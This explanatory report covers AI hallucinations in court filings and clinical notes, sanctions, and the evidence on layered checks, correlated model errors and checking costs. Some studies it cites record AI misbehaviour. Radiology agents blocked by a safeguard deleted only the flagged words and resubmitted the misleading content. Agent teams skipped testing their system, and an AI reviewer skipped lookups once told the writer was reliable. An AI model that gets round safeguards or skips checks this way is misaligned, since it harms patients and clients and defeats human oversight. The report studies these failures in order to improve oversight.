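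Errors in clinical notes are harder to document because outsiders rarely see the notes. In 2024, researchers led by Allison Koenecke found that OpenAI's speech recognition program Whisper had added invented phrases or sentences to about 1% of the recordings they tested. The Associated Press reported the same year that a medical note-taking tool built on Whisper by the company Nabla deleted the original recordings. A doctor could read the note before signing it but could not check it against the recording. Newer systems have replaced that version of Whisper, but any tool that deletes its source material limits human review in the same way.

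### Rules, guidance and penalties

Courts disagree about whether they need special rules for AI. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's court rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court that fined Hersh had considered requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had checked the text. The court received 13 comments and decided against the rule because lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents.

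Florida's wording applies to every citation, whatever its origin, which is an advantage over rules that require statements about AI use. Such a statement can be true even if the document contains errors. Mealey's (2026) reported that a California lawyer swore she had used AI in limited ways or not at all for three documents. All three contained erroneous quotations, and a judge ordered her to explain them.

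The American Bar Association advised in July 2024 that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill). This lets firms do less checking on low-risk work, but it does not tell lawyers how much is enough. Lennon Murphy & Phillips adopted a more exact rule after false quotations appeared in a filing in 2025. The firm's lawyers must compare every citation and quotation with an official source and certify that they have done so before filing (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

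Legal publishers have had to add their own safeguards. When Judge Castel attached the invented Varghese opinion to his 2023 ruling in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis imported its text and linked its citations. They removed the text within days, as UNC Law Library recounts, and now put warnings on decisions that discuss false authorities.

Some penalties have become severe. The law firm Dinsmore & Shohl reports that the Sixth Circuit imposed sanctions of more than $100,000 on two lawyers. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a court in Illinois ordered a firm to pay $49,500 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over a brief with 14 misrepresented legal points. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York trademark case that the lawyer's client lost when the court entered a default judgment.

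These cases are exceptional. Vaquill found a payment in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median payment was $3,000. That is slightly more than the $2,500 hourly rate that the legal writer David Lat attributes to Dietderich. The amount often depends on how the lawyer reacts. Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming, so the $2,500 fine was partly for misleading the court. This gives lawyers a reason to admit errors promptly, but it may do less to encourage them to check their work before filing.

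Courts also differ on whom they hold responsible. In *Leiske*, the court fined Rollo $2,500 and did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. The highest local court in Washington, D.C., struck out a brief with four invented cases and held that every lawyer at the firm who had signed it shared some responsibility. It also said its power to impose sanctions was unclear, according to ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.'s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations*.

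### Has the error rate fallen?

The best sign of improvement is a decline in new cases. Robert reports that Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He also thinks there are not many cases "all things considered", although he has developed a citation checker and so might be expected to stress the danger.

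Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 decisions for earlier years. In December 2025, the database contained 712 decisions. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin has since added about 230 decisions from before 2026, some possibly issued in the last weeks of December 2025. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

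Decisions also come long after the filings they concern. The court in *Leiske* ruled in November on a brief from January, so many third-quarter decisions must concern documents filed much earlier in the year or in 2025. Florida's rule can hardly explain a worldwide decline that began before the rule could have had much effect.

Even a complete count would not measure the error rate. The number of decisions depends on four quantities:

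decisions = N × e × d × w

N is the number of filings prepared with AI, and e is the share of them that contain a hallucination. d is the share of those hallucinations that someone notices, and w is the share of noticed hallucinations that a court discusses in a written decision. Only the product of these four numbers is known.

From the first quarter to the third, the number of decisions fell by 19%. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew by 20% in that time and d and w did not change, the error rate fell by about 32% (1 − 0.81/1.2). But if the share of errors that people noticed fell by 19% and nothing else changed, the error rate did not fall.

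All four quantities may be changing. Growth in AI use is hard to measure, and Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* acknowledges this in its full title with the words "but Proving It Is Another Matter". Elrod observes that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements about real cases, which are harder to notice than invented cases. Judges may also start to mention a familiar problem only in passing, and Charlotin's rules would then exclude the decision. Better models may well have reduced the error rate, but not steadily, since the free version of ChatGPT produced a larger share of false case citations in late 2025 than in mid-2024.

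For the same reasons, the earlier rise does not show that guidance and sanctions failed. The number of American cases involving lawyers grew about fifteenfold in the year after the Bar Association's guidance, but lawyers were also using AI more and judges had learned what to look for. A rule like Florida's could at first increase the number of known cases by encouraging opponents to check citations more carefully.

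Three counts of American decisions from early June 2026, which UNC Law Library compares, show how much the result depends on where one looks:

| Source | Federal courts | State and territorial courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis, decisions with a warning | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw, decisions with a warning | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Charlotin and Westlaw list fairly similar numbers of federal decisions, but Charlotin lists more than twice as many state decisions. State courts handle far more cases than federal courts, yet they account for only about a third of his American entries. State court filings may contain fewer hallucinations, but it is at least as likely that busy local courts notice fewer of them or deal with them without publishing a decision.

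## How far do several safeguards together reduce errors, and at what cost?

Several safeguards together catch more errors than one, but usually fewer than their separate results suggest, because they tend to miss the same errors. In the most detailed layer-by-layer test, fixed rules and a model-based checker together prevented about a third of the serious errors that AI agents made in simulated radiology records. Computing is usually a small part of the cost compared with people's time, and checking a draft can take longer than doing the work without AI.

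### How errors pass through several checks

If each check fails independently of the others, the number of errors left is:

errors left = errors made × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

Each r is the recall of one check, meaning the share of errors it catches. Suppose a law firm has 1,000 citations, 20 of them faulty, and its checker has 84% recall, as GPT-5 did in Liu and colleagues' test. Suppose the checker also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 good citations. It would catch about 17 faulty citations, miss about 3 and raise 49 false alarms, so about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

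A reviewer then reads the citations that the checker passed. If the reviewer catches half of the remaining errors, an average of 1.6 are left. If the reviewer reads less carefully because the software found nothing wrong, and so catches only a tenth of them, the average is 2.9.

The formula still holds for the relaxed reviewer if r₂ is the recall on errors the checker missed. A firm that tests its reviewers with planted errors should therefore use errors that its checker misses.

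The formula also leaves out errors the checks create. If automatic correction spoiled good citations at the 17% rate found in Vladika and colleagues' tumour board test, it would turn about eight of the 49 flagged by mistake into new errors, half as many as the checker caught.

One remedy is to limit when a reviewer may change an answer. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) compared AI reviewers that could overrule any proposal with reviewers that first had to meet a fixed condition. When a Qwen model reviewed 192 proposals, half of them correct, the condition kept it from replacing eight correct proposals with wrong ones but also blocked two useful repairs.

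### Why test results overstate precision

The same checker has higher precision when errors are more common. If 250 of the firm's 1,000 citations were faulty, its precision would be 85% instead of about 25%.

About a quarter of the citations in Liu and colleagues' test were faulty, and Claude Code had the best F1 score, 68.8%. F1 combines precision and recall, and it depends on how common errors are. If Claude Code kept the same recall and false alarm rate in documents where 2% of citations are faulty, its precision would fall from 76% to about 17%, and its F1 score to about 26%. This rough estimate treats each warning as one citation.

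### Why checks miss the same errors

Two checks can fail together because their models learned from similar text or read the same source. In the pharmacy example, if one model drafts an answer from last year's Act and another checks the draft against the same version, both will miss the amendment. A lawyer who opens that version may miss it too.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two models both accept:

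both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent. This rises to 5% if the weaker model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts.

The researchers measured these correlations for 15 open models from five families. With classifiers that use the models' internal activity, the average ρ was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example, a correlation of 0.26 raises the share of false claims that both models accept from 0.5% to about 2.2%.

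Pairing models from different families hardly reduced shared errors. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more, so an organisation should choose a checker mainly by testing candidates on its own documents.

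Models that fail on the same question often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

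A model that judges answers can approve mistakes it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had Qwen2.5-72B judge answers from two other models. It marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

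Adding more judges brings little extra information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

When all nine model judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the doctors' traffic light described earlier, which averages ratings from three model families.

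The share of questions that every model gets wrong varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics test, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. On a graduate-level science test, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models, but a system can use those correct answers only if it can identify them.

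### Does a different model make a better checker?

A different model usually checks a draft better than the model that wrote it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy improved after a checker filtered the answers. The gain was largest when the writer and checker came from different model families and smallest when a model checked itself.

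This seems to conflict with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that mixing families makes little difference, but the tasks differed. Lu and colleagues' checkers judged model-written answers, while Gorbett and colleagues' models judged fixed claims that none of them had written. A checker from another family may avoid a preference for its own reasoning but still make many of the same factual mistakes as the model that wrote the answer.

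In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that six small open models favored their own answers to questions about medical images. When checking their own work, the models accepted 71% of wrong answers. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had produced the answer itself.

When the models answered the question again without seeing their original answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. A narrower test worked better. The model picked one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

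A model can therefore check its own work usefully if the check adds something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why such a check can help, including that it focuses on one claim at a time and searches for evidence that the first attempt missed.

### Adding safeguards one at a time

The best way to measure what a safeguard contributes is to run the same system with and without it. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tested a filter on citations that a model had extracted from 50 court judgments. *VeriSim* (2026) used a language model to play patients and tested two ways of keeping its statements consistent with the case. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) added two safeguards in turn to agents that write radiology records.

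| System and safeguard | Error rate without | Error rate with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal citations: filter | 11.7% | 0.9% | 92% |
| Simulated patients: instructions to check | 24.2% | 17.8% | 26% |
| Simulated patients: check against a medical database | 24.2% | 6.7% | 72% |
| Radiology agents: fixed rules | 19.4% | 16.7% | 14% |
| Radiology agents: fixed rules and a model-based checker | 19.4% | 13.2% | 32% |

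The legal filter removed 29 of the 31 false citations, along with 7 valid ones. Its task was easy because, for most citations, it only had to check whether they appeared in the judgment. In the patient simulation, a database reduced errors much more than instructions alone, which fits the evidence that a check needs new information.

The radiology test is closest to the layered systems organisations use. In October 2026, six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, worked through 91 versions of 48 invented cases. They recorded who had been told of a finding, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up appointments. Many versions included a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body.

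Eleven fixed rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and belonged to the right examination. A language model then checked whether the sources supported the entry. The fixed rules prevented about 14% of the serious errors, and the model prevented about 21% of those that remained. The effect of the rules alone is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5.

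With both safeguards, 17.4% of the cases with a misleading document still ended in a serious error. The agents had usually read the document, and 58% of their false written statements with serious consequences cited it. A citation check will pass such a statement because a real source supports it. Replacing the checker with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not improve results further in the two agents tested.

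In three of the 48 cases, all six agents made a serious error without the added safeguards, which would be very unlikely if their errors were independent. The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. Without the added safeguards, the error rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

The safeguards rightly blocked an action in 170 runs, but 41 of those runs still ended in a serious error. Some agents deleted only the blocked words and resubmitted the misleading content.

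Removing a safeguard can also show which errors each check does not prevent. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that answers general questions with Llama3-8B. Removing its citation check made the citations much worse but hardly changed how often the answers were right. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a system for patients that scores clinical risk and hallucination separately. Without the clinical risk check, the system approved 98% of answers for release, but 2% were unsafe, so checking facts alone did not ensure safe advice.

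### When no one is responsible for the whole

Adding reviewers can lower each one's recall if they all assume that someone else is responsible. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this in teams of AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The task had two incompatible goals, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient under $1,000.

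With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

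Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

The same behaviours explained the gap less clearly on another task, a news recommender. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after being given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. The study tested only Claude models and measured how they balanced safety against cost, not how often they hallucinated. Still, a law firm or hospital can apply the same remedy by naming one person who must check the finished document.

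An AI reviewer may also check less if it trusts the writer. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs and could look up each figure. Its instructions set a penalty for every lookup and every missed error. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told this rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was 3% instead, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. A safer design would require a minimum number of lookups regardless of the writer's record.

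### What checking costs

Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to check each citation in the earlier example. Checking the 66 flagged citations takes 5.5 hours and finds 17 errors, or about 20 minutes per error. Checking the other 934 takes another 78 hours. If the lawyer finds half of the remaining errors this way, each one takes about 49 hours to find. This may be worthwhile before a major court filing, but checking a random sample would make more sense for internal notes.

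The value of a warning system therefore depends on its precision. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on American food benefits, where states will have to pay part of the cost if their error rates are too high. In the simulation, staff either searched cases that a statistical model rated as risky or started with specific problems flagged by AI. Reviewing cases by risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining the two methods.

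The simulation assumed that 80% of the AI's warnings would be right and that each would take five minutes to review, so reviewers would spend about six minutes per real error. In the radiology test, only 32% of blocked actions would have caused an error. If the AI's warnings were right only that often, reviewers would spend about 16 minutes per real error. Chohlas-Wood found that the advantage held under a wide range of assumptions, but noted that AI's ability to find these payment errors is largely unproven.

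Extra computing is cheap by comparison. Lijo found that having a small model draft and a larger model review cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Neither method let an error through in 20 briefs, so the combination was no more accurate. But Lijo's more than 500 model sessions cost $9.27 in total at list prices, less than a few minutes of a lawyer's time.

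In clinical measurements, AI drafts often, but not always, save time even after editing. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that included editing and found a significant overall saving. Results varied widely, and the pattern of published results suggests studies with little or no saving may be missing. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, an orthopaedic practice took 81 seconds to write a note and 55 seconds to edit an AI draft.

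A comparison in emergency departments found no such saving. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that the same 164 clinicians spent a median of 19.2 minutes editing with AI notes and 18.4 minutes without them, a difference that could be due to chance. They did finish their notes hours earlier with AI. The effect on time also varies between users. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one of three radiologists wrote reports 27% faster with AI drafts, while another took 9% longer, although the slowdown was not statistically significant.

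Human review of draft clinical notes takes time, but skipping it would leave serious errors in them. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in healthcare, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, editing a draft took 4.5 minutes on average.

### When checking costs more than doing the work

AI assistance takes longer than unaided work if prompting, checking and repairs take longer than doing the task from scratch. Lijo reanalysed OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks, in which an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to write one. If experts redo every unusable draft from scratch, they save time only if at least 28% of drafts are usable (113.5/404). Experts preferred GPT-5's draft to human work 39% of the time. If those drafts count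 as usable, the whole process would be 1.12 times as fast as unaided work. If every draft were usable, it would be about 3.6 times as fast, because experts would still have to review them all.

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that in law, the need to check AI output cancels much of its benefit. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) says that checking is light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Above the Law describes a hypothetical tool that replaces ten hours of research with an answer containing 25 citations, and suggests that checking them could take eight hours or more. Eight hours would be about 19 minutes per citation. At five minutes each, checking would take about two hours, and most of the time saved would remain.

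Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* objects that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence and that lawyers can use AI for the parts of a case where it helps. The disagreement is largely about how long checking takes, which varies with the task. Confirming that a case exists may take a minute, while confirming that it supports a new argument may require reading the whole opinion. A lawyer working without AI would also have had to read it, so the reading is not always extra work.

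Time saved must also be weighed against additional errors. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the increase in the share of wrong results. In one experiment, consultants were given a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who used the model and had training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The tool was therefore worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245).

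The same reasoning shows when an organisation can stop checking. Suppose a share q of drafts contains an error, finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if:

q > κ / (c − R)

If checking a draft takes 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10, and missing one loses 600 minutes, review saves time only when more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below that, an organisation would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.
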